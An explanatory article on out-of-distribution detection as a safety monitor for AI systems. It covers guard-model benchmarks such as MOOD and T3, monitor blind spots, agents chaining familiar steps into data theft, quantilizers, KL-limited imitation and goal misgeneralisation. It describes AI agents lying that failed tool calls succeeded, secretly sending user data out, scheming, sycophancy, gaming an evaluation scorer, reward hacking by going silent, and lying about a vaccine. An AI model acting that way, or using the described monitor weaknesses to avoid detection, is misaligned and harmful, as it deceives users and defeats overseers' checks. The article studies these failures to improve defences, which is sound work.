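Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in the New York Times, sets out his evidence. Mestre found the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says his team identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Claude later analysed. The team had not published this finding, but had shared drafts and other details with Claude while using it for their work.

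The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other materials from Mestre, which seemed to confirm that he had used Claude extensively in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others in the field had known about the systems for years. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

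These statements can all be true. On the evidence so far, the array had not appeared in the published literature, but a group of specialists already knew about it, so it was not new to history in Boden's sense. Whether it was new to Claude depends on what was in the model's training data or instructions, and outsiders have not been able to inspect either fully. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic gave the agents five example enzymes but did not disclose the exact prompts.

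Mestre does not claim to know how Claude found the system. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says the model could have trained on his work, but he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, notes in the same article that research groups often arrive at the same result. If Claude rediscovered the system independently, its finding would be psychologically new, which would be a real achievement but a smaller one than the announcement implied.

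### How a detector inherits the ambiguity

A detector of new ideas needs a comparison set and a measure of sameness, so building one means taking a side in all these disputes. A detector that looks for the same text in the training data would flag Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 74 as new, and so would one with a complete list of theorems known in August 2026. A detector that measures embedding distance from other mathematical texts might well classify the disproof as familiar, because it uses standard objects and notation. Compared with Astra's own attempts at the problem, the disproof is ordinary.

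A historically new proof can be in distribution, just as a new photograph of a poodle can, and it could be quite unsurprising under a good model of mathematical papers. Conversely, a Swahili translation of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would be unusual relative to an English corpus.

If a detector measures novelty by the distance to the nearest known idea, adding more known ideas to the comparison set can lower an item's novelty score but never raise it. A verdict of "new" is therefore always provisional, but a larger set can't overturn a verdict of "old" that comes with a matching source. For example, no detector could have matched the enzyme system to Mestre's unpublished drafts without access to them.

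A detector trained on expert judgements inherits the experts' disagreements. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, a detector that perfectly imitated one group of reviewers would have disagreed with the other group about 44% of the time on which ideas were among the best or worst. The best language-model judge they tested agreed with the reviewers' ranking only 53.3% of the time.

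## How well detectors of unfamiliar conversations catch harmful ones

An OOD detector can give an operator only an indirect warning of harmful conversations, because harmless conversations can be unfamiliar and harmful ones can be familiar. The table shows the four possible cases, using the past harmless conversations of an English-language assistant as the reference distribution.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
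|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one | A user gets help with a fake notice from a bank that asks for a password |
| Unfamiliar | A user asks for the recipe in Swahili | The assistant says that a payment went through, although the payment system reported an error |

An OOD detector should flag the bottom row. A guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, should flag the right-hand column. If the guard model misses the false payment confirmation, an OOD detector may catch it. But the detector won't help with the fake notice, which reads like the genuine notices people often ask for, and it will raise a false alarm about the Swahili recipe. Whether the detector is worth adding depends on how common each case is and how well the detector works.

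### Anthropic's detector for strange requests

Researchers at Anthropic tested this idea in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), using one collection of ordinary requests for help and another of harmful prompts. They recorded a language model's activations on the ordinary requests only, then scored new prompts by a variant of Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations lie from the reference data relative to its spread. The variant calculates the distance with the correlations between activations included, then subtracts the distance calculated without them. Unusual combinations of activations therefore score high, even if no single activation is unusual.

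Without harmful examples, the best detector used the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters and separated the two collections with an AUROC of about 0.85. Ten harmful prompts raised its AUROC to 0.94. A detector using a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten examples, so the examples helped slightly more than making the model 4,000 times larger.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most harmful prompts when false alarms have to be rare. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, this detector would catch about 19% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 45% at the same rate.

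The method measures distance from ordinary requests, so it doesn't depend on which harmful examples the researchers happened to have. They considered this an advantage but acknowledged that it made the method worse at this particular task. The harmful prompts were also a separate dataset, so the detector may have picked up differences between the datasets other than harmfulness.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

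Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers often test safety monitors on the wrong task. Their subject is image classifiers, where a monitor should reject wrong predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A monitor that rejects inputs from outside the training distribution can reject correct answers, because some of those inputs may still be within the model's scope. It can also let errors through when a familiar input is outside that scope.

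Their example of brightened photographs shows how large the difference can be. A classifier was right on 93.7% of the original test images and on 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000 images of each kind and flags exactly the brightened ones, which is perfect OOD detection. It catches 196 of the 259 errors, but it rejects 804 correct answers and misses the 63 errors on the original images.

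Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of a network and an unfamiliar dataset. They concluded that very good results on OOD tests can "give a false impression of safety" and that such tests don't identify the monitor that best catches errors. They recommend testing directly for errors, which is easy when the correct labels are known.

The same argument applies to harm, although a response can be harmful without being wrong, as when an assistant gives accurate instructions for a crime. Tests of a safety monitor therefore need conversations labelled as harmful, including some that involve kinds of harm the monitor's developers did not anticipate.

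### Keeping seven kinds of failure out of the training data

This is why Feng and colleagues used restricted training data for their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). If they had instead invented new kinds of failure to test existing guard models, developers would probably have trained the next guard models on those failures too.

The researchers took prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had released with its 2022 paper. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each response was. The seven excluded kinds of failure are:

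- jailbreaks (583 conversations)
- deception about missing tools (1,458), where the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks or claims that a failed action succeeded
- hidden tool use (1,488), where it secretly does something nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data to a third party
- insecure code (1,998), where it writes a program with a security flaw
- scheming (1,006), where its written reasoning shows that it is concealing a harmful aim
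- extreme sycophancy (2,203), where it flatters the user at the expense of the truth
- controlling behaviour (1,499), where it subtly steers the user into harmful actions

In one conversation about a missing tool, a user asks for a gym playlist. The music service returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready. Every tool call in the training data succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard model was not trained to detect false claims that a failed call had worked.

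Training and test data were least clearly separated for controlling behaviour. The language model that checked for overlap matched 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations to the description of controlling behaviour, compared with 0.3% for sycophancy. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to mistakes by the checking model, but controlling behaviour may still be more familiar to the guard model than the other failures.

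### Adding unfamiliarity to a guard model's score

Feng and colleagues tested four ways of measuring unfamiliarity. One is the perplexity of a language model they fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. Another is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's last-token activations on a given conversation and its activations on those safe conversations. They also tried taking the highest score from five guard models, and asking a general instruction-following model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable.

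They combined a guard model with an OOD detector by adding the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is as large as possible without reducing recall on harmful conversations of the familiar kind. The researchers didn't use any of the seven new failures to choose it, since an operator wouldn't have examples of them. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of 1 and a Mahalanobis distance of 90 gets a combined score of 5.5 and sets off an alarm. With a distance of 60, it gets a 4 and passes.

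Each monitor's actual threshold was set to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as the training data. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
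| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar harmful conversations, which the guard model already caught about nine times out of ten. On the seven new failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. Every monitor missed more than 98% of the insecure code.

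The gain also depends on the threshold. Adding both detectors raised the overall average only from 33.7% to 35.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but from 44.1% to 50.2% at a rate of 2%.

The other two methods performed worse. Five guard models together averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model, because their scores were highly correlated. The instruction-following model's stated uncertainty reached only 10.3% on its own, but adding it to the guard model gave 41.2%.

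### How odd behaviour gets lost in the score

The perplexity detector averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so a few surprising tokens have little effect. Suppose each token in a 500-token conversation has a negative log-probability of 2 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 7.4. If ten of those tokens rise to 8 nats because the assistant makes a strange tool call, the average rises only to 2.12 nats and the perplexity to 8.3. Extreme flattery affects many more tokens. If 150 of the 200 tokens in a sycophantic conversation rise from 2 to 3 nats, the perplexity is about 15.6.

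Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they examined example conversations token by token. It explains why perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with tools. Adding perplexity even reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%. Because the combined monitor still flags only 1% of safe conversations, those with a suspicious guard score but ordinary wording can fall below the threshold when high perplexity pushes others above it.

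Activations can also lose the relevant information because a guard model only has to learn distinctions that separate safe from unsafe conversations in its training data. It did not have to check whether a tool call had failed in training, so it may represent honest and dishonest reports of a tool call in much the same way. The image classifier that confused dogs with cats in Li and colleagues' experiment had the same problem.

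A plot of the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B, fits this explanation. Conversations like those in training lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, with sycophantic and controlling ones near it. Insecure code and tool deception lay further away, and Mahalanobis distance improved recall on these two by the largest factor. But their recall started near zero, and for insecure code it rose from 0.0% to 3.2% on this model.

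Activations from the model before guard training gave an average recall of 39.4%, compared with 44.8% after it, which suggests that the distinctions lost in training are not the whole explanation. The earlier activations may contain more of the relevant information, but they probably also vary in many irrelevant ways that hide it.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The detectors also flag harmless unfamiliar conversations, such as those Feng and colleagues translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of these on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance.

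Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance reduced the false-alarm rate on such conversations to 7.6%, while average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. An operator can therefore reduce a known kind of false alarm with a few added examples, although 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%.

Someone first has to notice each kind of false alarm and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Once the correction makes Swahili familiar, the detector may also be less likely to flag harmful conversations in Swahili, so the guard model would have to detect the harm itself. The experiment didn't measure this effect, and the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations to test it with.

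### Larger models and more varied training data

The table gives average recall for different model sizes, again including familiar harmful conversations.

| Base model | Guard model | With both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

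With both detectors, the smallest Qwen model did about as well as a guard model more than 20 times its size. Recall rose steadily with size for Qwen, but the combined monitor based on Gemma did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, didn't suit the largest model. The evidence that larger models generally do better is therefore mixed, and both model families date from 2024.

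A developer could also try to make guard models generalize better by training them on more kinds of failure. To test this, the researchers added six of the seven failures to the training data and measured recall on the one they left out. Recall could improve simply because the omitted failure resembled one of the six, so they also trained six separate guard models, each with one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If a model trained on all six failures together had higher recall than the six separate models combined, they would attribute the difference to the variety of failures in its training data.

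| Failure left out (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard model | Any of six guard models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Variety helped greatly with scheming and hidden tool use. On most of the other failures, the single model did about as well as the six together, or did worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

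The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, however, because each of the six models may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, for a combined false positive rate of up to 6%. Training on six other failures also raised average recall on the omitted one to 51.8%, from 31.3% for the original guard model. This is a bigger improvement than the OOD detectors gave, although it partly reflects similarities between failures, such as the two kinds of tool deception. Collecting examples of many failures looks like the better first step for a developer who can do it. An OOD detector can then add some protection against failures that nobody has collected.

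### Forty-six harmful conversations among ten thousand alarms

How useful a monitor's alarms are depends on how rare harmful conversations are. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. With a recall of 45.7% and a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor finds about 46 of the harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

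rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here, 0.46% of alarms, or about one in 220, are for harmful conversations. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 335 hours to check them all. The guard model alone would find about 39 harmful conversations with the same number of false alarms, so adding the OOD detectors finds about seven more.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one harmless conversation in 22,000. The benchmark has only 2,160 harmless conversations, too few to test a rate that low. Even the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on just the 22 highest-scoring harmless conversations, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

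Unfamiliar but harmless conversations add to the false alarms. If 10,000 of the million conversations were in Swahili and the Mahalanobis detector had been fitted on data with no Swahili, it would raise almost 10,000 more false alarms.

If harm were more common, with 1% of conversations harmful, nearly a third of the alarms would be correct. An operator can also use the monitor only to select conversations for a slower and more accurate check. If this check flagged 90% of the harmful conversations it received and 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 41 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones. This assumes that the features that mislead the monitor don't also mislead the second check. The second check also can't recover the 54 harmful conversations that the monitor missed.

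### Modelling safe prompts alone

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results without training on harmful examples. They argue that ordinary requests form a typical set and that attacks must depart from it to work. Their detector, T3, uses about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations as its reference.

T3 converts each prompt into three vectors, one from each of three embedding models. For each model, it draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain a fixed number of that prompt's nearest neighbours in the reference set. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, based on its nearest neighbours among the other prompts in the test batch, and records whether the ball contains any reference prompts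 and how many. This gives four numbers for each embedding model, or twelve in total. T3 learns which values are usual for safe prompts and flags prompts with unusual values.

The table gives results for one of the two versions of T3.

| Test set | Contents | AUROC | Reported false positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech and offensive posts | 0.991 | 3.5% |
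| AdvBench | Attack prompts | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| WildGuardMix | Harmful or adversarial prompts | 0.888 | 36.6% |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreaks | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Malicious instructions | 0.759 | 68.0% |

The paper defines the last column as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But the column may instead show the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector passes 95% of safe ones, because some of its figures fit that calculation better. One test used 46 attack prompts and 250 safe ones, and the reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another test used 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and the reported 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

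The difference matters for the service with a million conversations and 100 harmful ones:

| Test set | If the rate means false alarms at 95% recall | If it means misses at a false positive rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 95 found, 20,000 false alarms | 98 found, 50,000 false alarms |
| JailbreakBench | 95 found, 454,000 false alarms | 55 found, 50,000 false alarms |

Under both readings, T3 produces more false alarms than the monitors in MOOD, whose thresholds allow about 10,000. Part of T3's higher recall comes from its more lenient threshold.

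### Why the two sets of results differ

The test sets also explain much of the difference. On the hate speech benchmarks, the harmful items are social media posts and the safe items are requests to an assistant, so a detector could separate them by recognizing social media posts, hateful or not. Ruling this out would require harmless posts from the same source. T3's nearly constant results across languages raise a similar doubt because the paper doesn't report false alarms on harmless prompts separately for each language, and the Swahili result in MOOD shows why this breakdown matters.

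MOOD is harder for detectors that read only the prompts, because the scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour in it appear only in the responses. These detectors can't recognize such behaviour, however well they model safe prompts.

T3 may also benefit because the benchmarks put each harmful prompt in a batch with many similar ones, so the ball around it is small and contains few reference prompts. In real traffic, where harmful prompts are rare, the ball would often have to be large enough to reach ordinary prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measurements that depend on the batch, the reported error rate on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%.

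The results on malicious instructions are evidence against the claim that attacks must be atypical. In the same paper, plain Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, so malicious prompts usually looked more familiar than safe ones. T3 did much better on attacks disguised as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the test included only 46 of these attacks, and all the safe prompts came from a single collection, so T3 may have responded to differences in style.

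T3 and MOOD also have different reference distributions. T3's consists largely of ordinary instructions, so abusive language is unfamiliar. The safe conversations in MOOD include calm answers to hostile or disturbing prompts, so an unpleasant subject alone doesn't make a conversation unfamiliar.

Ganguly and colleagues also tried a reference set closer to MOOD's, drawn from the Anthropic dataset that supplied MOOD's prompts. Responses that human raters had preferred counted as safe, and rejected ones counted as harmful. Every method they tested, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity in the "safe" responses and to very small differences between the two responses in each pair, sometimes only a single word. They conclude that T3 needs carefully chosen safe examples, and they suggest using a system that can reason about intent for cases near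 the boundary.

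## Why a harmful plan can be made of familiar steps

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of actions, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message. A monitor that scores each action separately may rate them all as familiar, even if together they do serious harm.

### Two identical uploads

Consider an agent with access to a company's customer database, and two plans it might carry out:

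| Step | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export the customer table | Export the customer table |
| 2 | Compress the file | Compress the file |
| 3 | Upload it to a storage account that the company owns | Upload it to a storage account that a stranger owns |

Plan A is a backup and Plan B is a theft, but they differ only in who owns the destination. A detector might score each action by how often it follows the previous one, much as Shaheen and Mendelson score pairs of features. If 20% of exports are followed by a compression and 50% of compressions are followed by an upload, both plans have an average surprise of 1.15 nats, and the detector can't distinguish them.

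Adding the address to the description of the third step helps only if the stranger's address looks unusual, and it may not if both accounts are with the same cloud provider. The detector could instead flag every address the company has never used. But if the company starts using 40 new addresses in a month and one belongs to a thief, 39 of the alarms are false. The rule would also miss an upload to a contractor whose contract ended yesterday if the company had been uploading to that account for years.

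The plan's steps don't show whether the transfer is authorised. The company can look up who owns the account and who approved the transfer, and the answer doesn't depend on how common such transfers are. Purpose can also matter, even when the destination is the same. An employee may copy the table to her work laptop to prepare a report or to take it to a competitor. The consequences depend on facts outside the plan, such as whether the table holds invented test data or medical records.

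In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Scoring the whole plan doesn't solve the problem, because almost every long plan is new. *Embodied Science* (2026), a paper on AI systems that run physical experiments, proposes guard models that read a plan and its history and estimate whether individually permitted actions are approaching an unsafe state. For example, a laboratory might let an agent raise the temperature of a mixture by up to 5°C at a time. Twelve 5°C steps raise it by 60°C, which may be enough to boil the solvent. To catch this, the guard model has to predict the combined effect of the steps,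 which requires more than a record of how often agents take them.

### Sampling from the best of what people do

Designers could restrict how an agent chooses plans instead of judging the plans after it proposes them. One proposal is to keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this idea with the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

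A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, for example how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by a utility function, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from what remains:

Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

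E_Q[c] = Σ_top γ(a)·c(a)/q ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c]

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If people would do something disastrous in 1 in 10,000 cases and q is 1%, the quantilizer does so in at most 1 in 100. It reaches this limit only if all the disastrous actions are among the top 1% by utility. If they are spread evenly over the ranking, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

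The bound holds whatever the utility function leaves out, which makes it attractive when designers can't specify everything they care about. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, highlights a theorem that we can't do better than quantilizing if all we know about the true cost is that the base distribution keeps it low on average. An easy approximation is to sample N actions from that distribution and take the best. If 1 in 10,000 actions is disastrous and N = 100, the chance that any of the samples is disastrous is just under 1%.

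The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent makes more decisions. If each decision carries the maximum 1 in 100 chance of disaster, an agent that makes 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, each of which people take 1% of the time, independently of the others. People would carry out the whole plan once in a million cases. But if an agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 1%, and the utility function ranks these three steps highest, the agent carries out the plan every time. Quantilizing whole plans with the same q would keep the rate at or below 1 in 10,000, but this requires a trustworthy base distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to obtain than one over single steps. How to train a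 quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### What a learned imitator leaves open

In practice, the base distribution usually has to be a model that imitates people. If people do something disastrous in 1 in 10,000 cases but the model does so in 1 in 1,000, the limit on the chance of disaster for q = 1% rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

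Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the gap between people and a model that imitates them is a serious weakness. They study reinforcement learning with a limit on KL(π‖β), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent π from the imitator β. This limit plays the same role as the penalty in preference training that keeps a model close to the original.

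Training an imitator makes sure that it gives reasonable probability to the things people do, but not that it rules out things people never do. For example, suppose the trusted people τ never take some action, the imitator β gives it a probability of 1%, and the agent π copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(π‖β) is zero and KL(τ‖β) is only 0.01 nats, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

When an agent switches entirely to a behaviour that has probability p under the imitator, its KL divergence from the imitator increases by ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats allows any behaviour with a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. This increase might occur only once, because after the switch the imitator predicts that the new pattern will continue.

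Cohen and colleagues prove that more data doesn't remove the problem for an ideal imitator, one that weighs every computable theory of how people behave and favors those with shorter programs. For each theory there is a rival that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that people will do whatever earns the agent the most reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the rival starts with about a millionth of the original theory's weight. Observations from before the event can't lower this ratio, because both theories predicted them equally well. Once the event occurs, the agent can act as the rival predicts with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however much data the imitator has seen.

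The argument depends on new events that are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that these do not run out quickly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

In one experiment, Mixtral, an open language model, played a student in a chat, and an agent fine-tuned from the same model played the teacher. The agent received reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the agent half of the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated this teacher better than the original model only 11% of the time.

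The silent-teacher experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. But silence is a mild failure. The theoretical argument also requires that strategies earning nearly maximal reward be simple, and the experiment doesn't test this. The proof assumes an ideal imitator that is impossible to build, so the theorem describes a worrying tendency but doesn't predict how often current models will fail.

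Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent's policy and the imitator's policy give to any set of outcomes. If designers limit this distance, the agent raises the probability only of actions that its flawed reward function ranks best, even if the imitator is perfect.

The proposed remedy is an imitator that considers several plausible theories of what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one theory assigns 90% to backing up a file and 10% to waiting, and another assigns 70% and 30%, the imitator assigns 70% and 10%. It asks a person with the remaining 20% probability. As long as the correct theory is among those it considers, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as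 strict as the same limit on divergence from people.

Requests for help become rare because the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and lead to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a handful of models when a mistake could be catastrophic.

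### The cost to good new ideas

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objects that a penalty on out-of-distribution plans would also prevent an AI from coming up with novel ideas. For example, if the base distribution would produce a plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% produces it at most once in ten million, whether the plan is a new cancer treatment or an act of sabotage. Cohen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

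Designers cannot use familiarity alone to allow a new mathematical proof while blocking the theft of the customer table. The proof may consist of standard steps, so a penalty on unusual steps could let it through, but that penalty would also let through the theft. A penalty strict enough to block unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps would stop the theft, but it would also block the proof.

One reply to Byrnes is that an AI should be pessimistic about plans whose value it can't estimate well, and should look for safe ways to learn more. Suppose it rates a new plan at 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and subtracts five standard deviations to get a cautious value. The result is −10, so it doesn't act. After a small experiment, it rates the plan at 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The cautious value is now 4, so it can go ahead. This answers the objection when a safe experiment exists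 and the AI knows how uncertain it is. It doesn't help with plans that can only be tested by carrying them out, or with an AI that is confident and wrong.

### Familiar moves towards the wrong goal

An agent can be confident and wrong because its training never showed which goal it was supposed to pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the standard example, a platform game in which the agent should reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that learned to run right does just as well as one that learned to get the coin. Researchers can tell the two apart only after moving the coin.

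The same report describes a hypothetical assistant that schedules meetings and has learned to prefer holding them in restaurants. When a user worries about infection, the assistant lies about how well a vaccine works to keep the meeting in a restaurant. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if a training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from a very different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

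In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether OOD detectors could catch goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin on the right, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. At each step, a detector decided whether the agent should ask for help. When it asked, a second agent, trained on the new levels, chose the action. For each detector, the researchers compared how often the agent got the coin with how often it asked for help.

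Five of the detectors measured the agent's uncertainty about which action to take. Two more used Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar items close to one point and then scores new items by their distance from it. One scored the image on the screen, and the other scored the agent's internal activations.

All of these detectors did better than never asking, but asking at random moments did significantly better than the five uncertainty detectors and about as well as Deep-SVDD. With the uncertainty detectors, the agent usually asked for help after it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when it passed the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

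To find out whether a better detector was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the new levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other detectors, but they asked in different places:

| Information available | Asked when the coin was on screen | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

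The system that used activations asked for help mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations don't represent the coin, because the agent never needed to detect it during training. The evidence is indirect, since a system can fail to use information that is available to it. But the explanation is consistent with how the classifier that Li and colleagues tested confused dogs with cats. If Trinh and colleagues are right, any detector that relies on the same activations would lack the same information.

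Benjamin Plaut, one of the researchers, has since described further work on CoinRun and a maze game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes one such maze game, in which a mouse has to find cheese that is in a corner during training and elsewhere later. Plaut reports that sophisticated OOD detectors did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after working on a level for a while without solving it. The rule relies on a sign of failure, so the agent doesn't have to recognize an unfamiliar coin. This works well in a game, where wandering about does little harm, but the agent would ask too late if its first wrong action were to upload a customer table to a stranger.

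### Asking for help before it is too late

Plaut argues that distribution shift is inevitable, so an agent should recognise when it is unsure and ask. The coin example shows why better training can't always replace asking. If a robot has only ever made coffee on an empty table, its experience doesn't show whether it is allowed to break a vase that is in the way.

Some errors can't be undone, which rules out learning by trial and error. If one of two doors leads to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward, an agent with no other information can only guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without further assumptions, even an agent with a mentor must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

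With further assumptions, they and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, obtain a positive result. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning method proposes an action for the current situation.
2. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
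3. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

To improve the learning method, the agent also asks the mentor at random times. As the number of steps grows, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

The key assumption, called local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If s and s′ are two situations, π(s) is the mentor's action in s, and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, then

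| μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

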